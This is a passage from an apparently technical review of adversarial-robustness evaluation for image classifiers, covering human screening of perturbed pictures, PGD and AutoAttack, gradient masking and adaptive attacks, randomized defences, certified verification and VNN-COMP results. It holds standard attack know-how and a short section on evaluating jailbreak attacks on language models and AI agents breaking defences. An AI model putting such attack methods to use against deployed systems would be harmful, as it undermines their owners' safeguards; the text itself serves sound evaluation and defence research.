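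Ordinary networks can also produce perturbations that influence people, but the effects are smaller. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten networks at once, adding a blur to imitate the eye, with changes of 32/255. They showed participants each picture for about 70 milliseconds. The 38 participants made more errors on these pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, so the extra errors did not come from noise alone. In another condition, both available answers were wrong, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane, and participants tended to choose the one the attack targeted. People with unlimited time generally still named the objects correctly, so Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the attack had fooled hurried observers without changing the true class.

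Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used changes of 2 to 16 steps. They showed participants two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. At two steps, people chose the version that the attack had pushed towards the named class on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the pictures. With nearly 400 participants, this small bias was statistically reliable. It does not make a picture invalid, because leaning slightly towards "cat" when forced to choose is very different from calling the picture a cat.

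There are few independent replications. Veerabadran and colleagues also report a brief-viewing experiment, but its participant numbers match those of Elsayed and colleagues in every group, so it appears to use the same data. *L-WISE* (2024) offers indirect support for the findings with robust networks. People learning new visual categories did better on unaltered test pictures after training on pictures that a robust network had selected and enhanced. Because the study combined selection with enhancement, its result does not isolate the effect of the perturbations.

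A dispute over more visibly altered images shows how much the answer options matter. Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could anticipate how machines would label such images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answers. People had apparently made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

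The same concern applies to an informal demonstration at 8/255, the usual budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes showing a lecture audience two attacked pictures with a short list of possible classes. Like the model, the audience mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Such pictures therefore exist at this budget, but two examples are too few to show how common they are.

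An evaluator also cannot assume that people share a robust model's mistakes. Reznik and colleagues tested robust models on pictures designed to make them disagree with each other. Even on the pictures that all ten viewers labelled the same way, the models agreed with the viewers only 45–55% of the time, about what guessing would give.

### Screening a test set

Before asking people about the labels, the evaluator should measure how much each perturbed picture differs from the original. Fort traced one published result, a robust accuracy near zero, to an error in the attack code. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round started from the previous round's output and could add another 8/255, so the total change could reach 160/255. Judges might well have called such pictures invalid, but because of the code error, not because the intended limit of 8/255 was too large.

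The evaluator then needs a sample of both the pictures that the model got right and those it got wrong. Judges should see one picture at a time, without a time limit and without knowing the original label or the model's answer. The sample should also include clean pictures, but no judge should see two versions of the same one. Judges should have a "cannot tell" option so that they don't have to guess. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used a separate first step in which people decided whether each image was a digit, so that the researchers could discard those that were not.

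Researchers should decide what makes a picture invalid before the judging starts. One option is to call a picture invalid if at least 70% of judges give the clean version its original label but fewer than half give that label to the altered version. If fewer than 70% give the clean version its original label, the picture was unclear from the start and should be counted separately.

Small samples can miss a substantial problem. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled 25 pictures at each difficulty level of an attack that overlays geometric masks, and their average accuracy was above 93%. That rules out a widespread loss of the original labels. But even if a sample of 25 contains no invalid pictures, the true share of invalid pictures could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. If a sample of 300 contains none, the limit falls to 1%.

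Automatic checks are poor substitutes for people. GPT-4 gave the original label for only 44% of the pictures that the team members labelled with 64% accuracy. The tested model's confidence can be even less useful. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) heavily perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures, reducing them to coloured noise, but the network kept its original answer with nearly 100% confidence. Detectors based on confidence flagged none of these pictures. Using another robust model to check the answer is also risky, because Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robustness and agreement with people across 17 models.

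A certificate covers the whole perturbation set, so there may be no attacked pictures to screen. The evaluator can instead give people an image editor that keeps changes within the perturbation budget and ask them to try to change each picture's correct label, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

Screening can bias the score. If the evaluator screens only the failures, removing pictures can only raise the score. If 10% of the 7,371 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues' model got right were also invalid, removing them too would lower the score from 79.49% to 77.7% (6,634 out of 8,536). Screening may also remove pictures that were difficult before the attack, which leaves an easier test set.

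Removing pictures whose correct answer has changed can make models harder to compare, because an attack produces different pictures for each model. If attacks on more robust models produce more of these invalid pictures, those models will have more of their failures removed. When one model's picture is invalid, deleting the original for every model keeps the test sets the same, but it may discard valid failures of the other models.

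A better approach is to search again whenever an attack produces an invalid picture. The evaluator looks for another perturbation of the same original, at the same budget or a smaller one, and counts a failure only if judges accept the new picture. If the search finds nothing for some originals, the evaluator can report a range, with one end counting them all as failures and the other counting them all as successes, as in the first and last rows of the table above.

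## Searching for perturbations that change the answer

An attack searches the perturbation set for an input that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and an attack finds a harmful perturbation for 4,000 of those. If the original labels are still correct for the altered pictures, robust accuracy is at most 50%. The search may have missed harmful perturbations for the other 5,000 pictures, so a better attack could lower this upper bound. An attack that finds no more harmful perturbations does not prove that the bound equals the true robust accuracy.

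Trying every perturbation is impossible. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so no known method is efficient in every case. Random sampling can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests of that system would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

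Occasionally a proof shows that an attack's estimate of robust accuracy is nearly right. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found an upper bound of 93.96% for an MNIST network with a proven lower bound of 93.32%. Without such a proof, confidence in the estimate depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched for perturbations.

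### One gradient step and many

Most attacks try to increase a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, uses the gradient of the loss, ∇L, once and spends the whole ℓ∞ budget in a single step:

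x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y)).

On a linear model this is the worst perturbation. On a curved one, the slopes can change along the way, and the step may overshoot or go in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

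xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y))],

where Π brings the result back into the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping every value to within ε of the original.

A picture with only two pixels shows the difference. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to the pixels in brightness steps, and let the correct class lead the wrong one by

g = 12 − 4δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₁δ₂.

The answer changes when this margin falls below zero. The slope of the margin is −4 + δ₂ for the first pixel and −2 + δ₁ for the second. Both slopes are negative at the start, and lowering the margin raises the loss, so the single-step attack with ε = 4 raises both pixels by 4. The margin falls from 12 to 12 − 16 − 8 + 16 = 4, so the model still gives the right answer.

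PGD with α = 3 does better:

1. Both pixels rise by 3. The margin is now 12 − 12 − 6 + 9 = 3.
2. The slopes at this point are −1 and +1, so the attack raises the first pixel again and lowers the second. This gives (6, 0), which clipping turns into (4, 0). The margin is 12 − 16 = −4, and the model is wrong.

With α = 1, two steps would have reached only (2, 2), where the margin is 4, and the attack would have needed four steps to succeed. After two steps, neither version finds the worst perturbation in the set, (4, −4), where the margin is −12, but any perturbation that changes the answer is enough to count the picture as a failure.

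PGD usually starts from a random point in the perturbation set, and evaluators often run it several times from different points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures and found that the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own models. Croce and Hein's stronger tests lowered the CIFAR-10 model's measured robust accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and the MNIST model's from 89.62% to 88.50%. However, the most successful single attack on the MNIST model did not use gradients.

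### Searching for the smallest perturbation

PGD needs a fixed budget. A minimum-distortion attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a well-known version by Carlini and Wagner, which maximises

L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖.

The number λ controls how heavily the attack penalizes larger perturbations. If λ is too high, the perturbation stays too small to change the answer, and if it is too low, the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack tries a series of values, halving the range each time, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. In the two-pixel example, the smallest perturbation that removes the margin is about (2.61, −2.61). PGD at ε = 4 shows only that the minimum distortion is no more than 4.

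A minimum-distortion attack is the better choice when there is no agreed budget or when the evaluator wants the full curve of robust accuracy against ε. Suppose it finds perturbations of size 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 on four correctly classified pictures. Robust accuracy on these four is then at most 50% at ε = 0.5 and at most 25% at ε = 1. PGD would need a separate run for each budget. Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the distortions the attack needed instead of its success rate, because an attack with no size limit should always succeed.

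For a single published ε, PGD is simpler and can perturb the input by the full ε. Perturbations that stop at the decision boundary can fail if the model differs slightly. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend that attacks carried over from another model use examples which that model misclassifies with high confidence.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

PGD has settings that an evaluator can choose badly, such as the step size and the loss. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures that survived the previous ones:

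1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** takes 100 steps and adjusts their size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. This catches failures that PGD misses because of a poor step size.
2. **Auto-PGD with a score ratio** uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn, those with the highest scores on the original picture. This catches failures hidden by vanishing gradients.
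3. **FAB**, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, is a minimum-distortion attack that also aims at nine classes. It searches near the decision boundary and can succeed on pictures where maximising a loss fails.
4. **Square Attack** is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per picture. It needs the model's scores but no gradients, so it can succeed when gradients are useless.

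The scale of the scores matters because multiplying them all by the same number changes no answer but can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Suppose the three highest scores are 10, 6 and 2, and the first belongs to the correct class. After multiplication by 100, the second class has a probability of about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The basic form of Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

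loss = −(correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

In the example, this is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication. One CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.22% under all four attacks together.

No single attack was reliable on every model. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, for five of the models Croce and Hein tested.

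| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, score ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10, clean 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, clean 91.51 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 | 57.23 |
| CIFAR-10, clean 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
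| MNIST, clean 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

Robust accuracy against all the attacks combined can be lower than against any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different pictures. A picture counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Averaging the attacks' success rates, or reporting only the best attack, would overstate robust accuracy.

The score-ratio attack was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best of the others, but targeting nine classes makes it slow. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) timed several versions of Auto-PGD on a robust model for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures. The cross-entropy version reduced accuracy to 37.43% in 648 seconds, and the nine-class version reduced it to 31.28% in 3,294 seconds. Their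 version, which starts with cross-entropy and then switches to the score ratio, reduced it to 31.40% in 648 seconds. The choice of loss can therefore change the measured accuracy by about six points with the same model, budget and number of steps.

### Which models RobustBench accepts

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and *VanillaBench* still described it in July 2026 as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Croce and colleagues accept only models for which they expect an automatic test to work:

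- The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. A model that rounds its inputs to a few levels, for example, gives gradient attacks nothing to follow.
- The model must be deterministic. Random components make gradients noisy, and the same input can get different answers.
- The model must not run an optimisation loop to produce its answer. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

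These rules exclude some defences that may be sound. Croce and colleagues accept this because they think defences that break the rules and have no certificate usually make attacks harder without making the model much more stable. They say they will relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models. Each entry also needs a public paper and the trained weights. If an outside attack lowers an entry's score, RobustBench records the lower score.

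Meeting the rules does not guarantee an accurate score. The CIFAR-10 model with 79.28% clean accuracy in the table keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small input changes alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradients become an unreliable guide for attacks. AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 18.50%, but when Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 starts instead of one, it fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result.

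### How weak tests overstate robustness

A gradient attack can fail even when the perturbation set contains many inputs that change the model's answer, because the gradients may not lead to them. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause it and a remedy for each.

Gradients can be missing or wrong because the defence includes a step such as rounding, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the defence unchanged to get the model's answer but replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. If the step is a filter that returns nearly the same picture, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the filter changed nothing. The resulting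 gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations.

A defence can also make gradients noisy by adding randomness, and the attacker then averages them over many random draws. Another defence feeds its output back into itself many times, which makes the gradients shrink towards zero or become extremely large. The attacker can then describe the picture with different variables, chosen so that this loop leaves the picture unchanged. The gradient then no longer has to pass through the loop.

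*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild each picture before classifying it, to try to remove the perturbation. With one compressor, accuracy was 78.84% under white-box PGD, about the same as the clean accuracy of 78.73%. A black-box attack lowered it to 48.76%, which should not have been possible if the white-box attack had worked properly. When the attacker used BPDA with a second network standing in for the compressor, accuracy fell to 0.98%. With another compressor, trained to produce realistic pictures, the white-box attack was stronger than the black-box attack, as expected. Accuracy was 21.98% under the white-box attack and 57.38% under the black-box attack, and an adaptive attack lowered it only to 21.10%.

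An attack with too few steps can be just as misleading. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied networks trained on single-step adversarial examples, which take less computation than training on PGD. Partway through one run, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data. The single-step attack used in training did not reveal the drop, and under three-step PGD, robust accuracy rose to 86%. Three steps of 2/255 can move a value only 6/255 from where it starts, although the budget was 8/255. But the main problem was that training had changed the network in a way that made short attacks fail. For the same reason, a test should never rely only on the attack used in training.

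### How many published defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and defeated the seventh partially. The other two defences trained the model on adversarial examples, and one of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

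After that, most researchers began to include adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, almost all published with an adaptive evaluation, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to maximise a loss that could rise without the answer changing, so even a perfect search might fail.

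Ordinary tests had been too weak as well. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

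These counts show that peer review and designers' evaluations of their own defences are weak evidence of robustness. They do not give the failure rate of defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defences to illustrate different ideas, and researchers who look for broken defences tend to study the suspicious ones.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* tested this by giving AI agents the paper and code for 51 implementations of real defences. The best agent succeeded on 21% of them. Another succeeded on only 13% of the real defences but on 75% of 24 versions rewritten as teaching exercises, which suggests that untidy research code caused much of the difficulty. These results date from March 2025 and don't show what AI agents can do now, because agents have improved greatly since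 then.

### Warning signs of a failed attack

Some results cannot occur if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five, and Carlini and colleagues add further checks:

- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** The white-box attack must be missing failures. Evaluators should compare the attacks picture by picture, because equal averages can hide the problem.
- **One step beats many.** *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) found this sign in the original evaluation of a defence called Sabre, where the model did better against 100 steps of PGD than against a single gradient step. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence.
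- **Random noise finds failures that gradients miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points from the perturbation set.
- **A larger budget does not lower the score.** A substantially larger budget should produce clearly more failures.
- **Accuracy does not reach zero as ε grows.** With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy cannot exceed 10% at ε = 128/255, where every picture can become the same grey square. At 255/255, it must be zero unless the model always gives the same answer. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that classify marks on ballots, and one attack still left 16% at 255/255.
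- **More steps keep helping.** The search has not finished, and the score is still too high. Doubling the number of steps should make almost no difference.

*MemLoss* (2025) includes an example of the last check. A CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000 steps of PGD, but ten starts of 40 steps each gave 51.86%. An attack that has stopped improving with more steps can still miss failures, so evaluators should vary the starting points too.

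A warning sign shows that the attack needs work, but the model may still be robust. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack reduced accuracy by two points more than the gradient attacks did, but robust accuracy was still about 88%. An attack may also need work when none of the signs appear. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to treating the five signs as a complete test, because some defences with random noise hide their gradients without showing the signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

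The checks therefore cannot replace an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to ask why existing attacks fail and then build one that avoids the obstacle. The attack should target the whole defence, including any filter in front of the model, and maximise a loss that rises only when the model gets closer to a wrong answer. Running the same attack on the undefended model also helps, because if it fails there too, the attack itself is faulty.

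### Models with random components

Some defences randomly add noise to the picture, transform it or choose between several networks. The same input may then get different answers, so the evaluation needs a new definition of when the model gets an input wrong. If an altered picture fools the model in 10% of runs, an attacker with ten independent attempts succeeds at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The threat model therefore has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets and what the attacker knows about the randomness. Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the model makes its random choices but cannot predict them.

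To attack a randomized model, the evaluator averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step, which reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of about 4.5. They ran each model five times and reported the mean. Robust accuracy was lower than in the original paper for all nine results they checked, and more than 10 points lower for seven of them. One model's robust accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. FAB left the same model with 63.07% robust accuracy, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different random draw can restore the right answer.

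Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random choices and attacking the resulting deterministic model. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it. Evaluators should also double the number of gradients they average, as they do with the number of steps, and check whether the score falls.

Both precautions matter for defences designed to make averaging difficult. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) places a randomised set of four small filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and trains them so that their gradients point in different directions, which makes the average gradient small and noisy. The paper reports a robust accuracy of 74.30% under AutoAttack at 4/255, with a clean accuracy of 84.66%. The attacker in that test knew the classifier but not the filters, so the 74.30% is not an estimate of white-box robust accuracy. The paper also reports gains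 under adaptive attacks that average gradients, and the defence should be judged by those results.

### Whether evaluation is getting harder

Adversarial attacks on image classifiers are unusually easy to evaluate because the attacker has a clear goal, the allowed perturbations have a precise limit, and anyone can check whether the label changed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that researchers have moved on to large language models, where problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

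They argue that success against a language model often means getting a harmful answer, which is a matter of judgement. Researchers frequently use another language model as the judge, and a defence that filters answers in much the same way can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. There is usually no limit ε on the size of the change, since a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input was. Text changes in whole units rather than by small amounts, so gradients are a poor guide, and people still find worst-case inputs that automatic searches miss. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second laboratory may be unable to repeat a test.

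If that is right, several of the checks described above have no direct equivalent. An evaluator cannot plot accuracy against a budget if there is no budget, and if gradients are expected to work badly, a gradient attack doing worse than a black-box attack is no longer evidence of an error.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the field has moved from artificial problems to real ones, which were always this hard. This is compatible with their main claim, because a problem can be both more realistic and harder to evaluate. Another is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the worst ones and doubt that current tests could measure it reliably. For scientific progress, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, as ℓp limits made claims about image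 classifiers testable. They do not recommend abandoning the real problems, and they think demonstrating a harmful attack is worthwhile for security even if nobody can measure the harm exactly.

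## Proving stability or bounding how often it fails

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the set changes the model's answer on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model gets right and that have a certificate. In the earlier example, the attack found no failure on 5,000 of 10,000 test pictures. If a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, certifies 4,200 of these, robust accuracy lies between 42% and 50%, because the other 800 are undecided.

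A verifier must be sound, meaning that it never certifies a picture that has a harmful perturbation. It does not have to be complete, meaning that it can settle every picture given enough time. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" for some pictures. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, say that verifiers rely on approximate bounds because of this difficulty.

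### Interval bounds

A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a picture with two pixels, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to them, each at most one brightness step up or down. The network has two neurons with inputs

z₁ = δ₁ + δ₂ and z₂ = δ₁ + 0.5δ₂,

and the correct class leads the wrong one by

g = 0.8 + ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂).

The unaltered picture has a margin of 0.8. To certify it, a verifier must show that g stays positive for every permitted change. Interval bound propagation carries a range through the network one layer at a time:

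1. z₁ lies between −2 and 2, and z₂ between −1.5 and 1.5.
2. After the ReLU, the ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1.5.
3. The margin is at least 0.8 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.7.

A negative bound does not show whether a picture is stable. This picture is stable, because the lowest margin under any permitted change is 0.3, at δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = −1. The bound is loose because it combines an output of 0 from the first neuron with 1.5 from the second, and no single picture produces both. The second neuron outputs 1.5 only when both pixels rise by a full step, and then the first neuron outputs 2 and the margin is 1.3.

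Interval bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. Suppose each layer rotates a pair of values by 45 degrees, and each value can initially vary by 1 in either direction. The computed intervals are √2 times as wide after one layer and twice as wide after two. But two rotations turn the original square of possible values by 90 degrees, so it still fits the original intervals. After 20 layers, the computed intervals are 1,024 times as wide as they need to be.

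### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input, so that opposing effects can cancel. It encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input runs from l, below zero, to u, above zero, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper line for the second neuron is 0.5z₂ + 0.75. With α = 0.5 for the first neuron, the margin satisfies

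g ≥ 0.8 + 0.5(δ₁ + δ₂) − 0.5(δ₁ + 0.5δ₂) − 0.75 = 0.05 + 0.25δ₂.

The δ₁ terms cancel, and the lowest value is −0.2. This is much better than the −0.7 from intervals, but it still doesn't prove stability. The bound depends heavily on α. With α = 0 it is again −0.7, and with α = 1 it is −1.2. The α-CROWN method therefore adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

### Branch and bound

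The remaining error comes mostly from not knowing whether the second neuron is on or off. Branch and bound splits the problem into those two cases and bounds each one separately:

- If z₂ ≤ 0, the second neuron outputs 0, and the margin is at least 0.8.
- If z₂ ≥ 0, it outputs exactly z₂. With α = 0.5 again, g ≥ 0.8 + 0.5(δ₁ + δ₂) − (δ₁ + 0.5δ₂) = 0.8 − 0.5δ₁, which is at least 0.3.

Both bounds are positive, so the picture has its certificate. Repeating the calculation for a general budget of ε steps shows how much each method can prove about the same network:

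| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Certifies budgets below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.8 − 1.5ε | 0.53 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.8 − ε | 0.8 |
| Linear relaxation with one split | 0.8 − 0.5ε | 1.6 |

The true minimum distortion for this two-neuron network is 1.6. An evaluator who used only intervals would be off by a factor of three.

Every split can double the number of cases, so 30 uncertain neurons could produce about a billion cases. In practice, a verifier drops a case as soon as its bound turns positive, and it never has to split a neuron whose input keeps the same sign over the whole perturbation set. The number of splits it needs depends on the network, the picture and ε.

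### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property the output must have, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result.

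α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, came first. It had also taken first place in 2024, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its two developers had created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed at some distance, with 2,679 and 2,637.

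The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on four sets of image classifiers.

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

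A network's size alone doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The largest network has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every task on it, though some of those tasks let only a single pixel change, which leaves far less to prove. The transformers were hard even at a perturbation budget of 1/255, because they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

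To make the CIFAR-100 tasks harder, their designers removed the pictures that plain linear relaxation could certify, so these percentages are not certified accuracies. The remaining tasks do show what branch and bound adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack and then linear relaxation, proved none of them, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

The competition also covers tasks outside image classification, such as aircraft collision avoidance, and a few tasks that use shearing or camera movement instead of norm-limited changes.

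### When a proof is wrong

Verifiers can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum, although these counts include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply it. Vibecheck had no incorrect results, and α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark that its own team had built to catch unsound verifiers by hiding counterexamples from ordinary attacks.

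A tool's mistakes are easy to miss when nobody knows the right answer. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, while no other tool managed more than 123. This perfect score is weak evidence until someone checks the proofs, because the benchmark's designers had left out most pictures on which a strong attack succeeded. A tool that always answered "stable" would therefore have risked few penalties, and the designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT also settled only 49 of the CIFAR-100 tasks and gave seven incorrect results on another benchmark.

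Rounding can also invalidate a certificate. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds every intermediate result, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the software version. For this reason, the 2026 rules specified which software would check counterexamples. If a tool's counterexample broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool was not penalized, but the counterexample did not count against another tool's proof. An evaluator can leave room for rounding by requiring the proven margin to exceed a small positive number instead of zero.

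### Certified accuracy beside attack results

Verifiers work best on networks trained to be verifiable. Certified training computes a bound on the worst-case loss for each training picture and adjusts the weights to lower it. The leading methods compute this bound with intervals, and though intervals are loose, training finds weights for which they are informative. Two of these methods also use attacks during training. SABR propagates only a small box around an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the interval loss and the loss under PGD.

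The table gives the highest certified accuracies for ℓ∞ budgets, with clean accuracy in brackets. The 2025 figures come from CTBench, a benchmark by Mao and colleagues, as quoted by Kaulen and colleagues. The 2026 figures for CIFAR-10 come from Ladner and colleagues, and the other two 2026 figures come from Kaulen and colleagues. The last column gives attack results for different networks, which Kaulen and colleagues retrained with published settings.

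| Data and budget | Certified, 2025 | Certified, 2026 | Under attack, retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.90% (98.74%) | 94.00% (98.52%) | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.41% (78.82%) | 66.04% (83.54%) | 68.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.41% (54.28%) | 35.49% (57.19%) | 38.77% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 27.73% (35.97%) | 30.67% (39.75%) | – |

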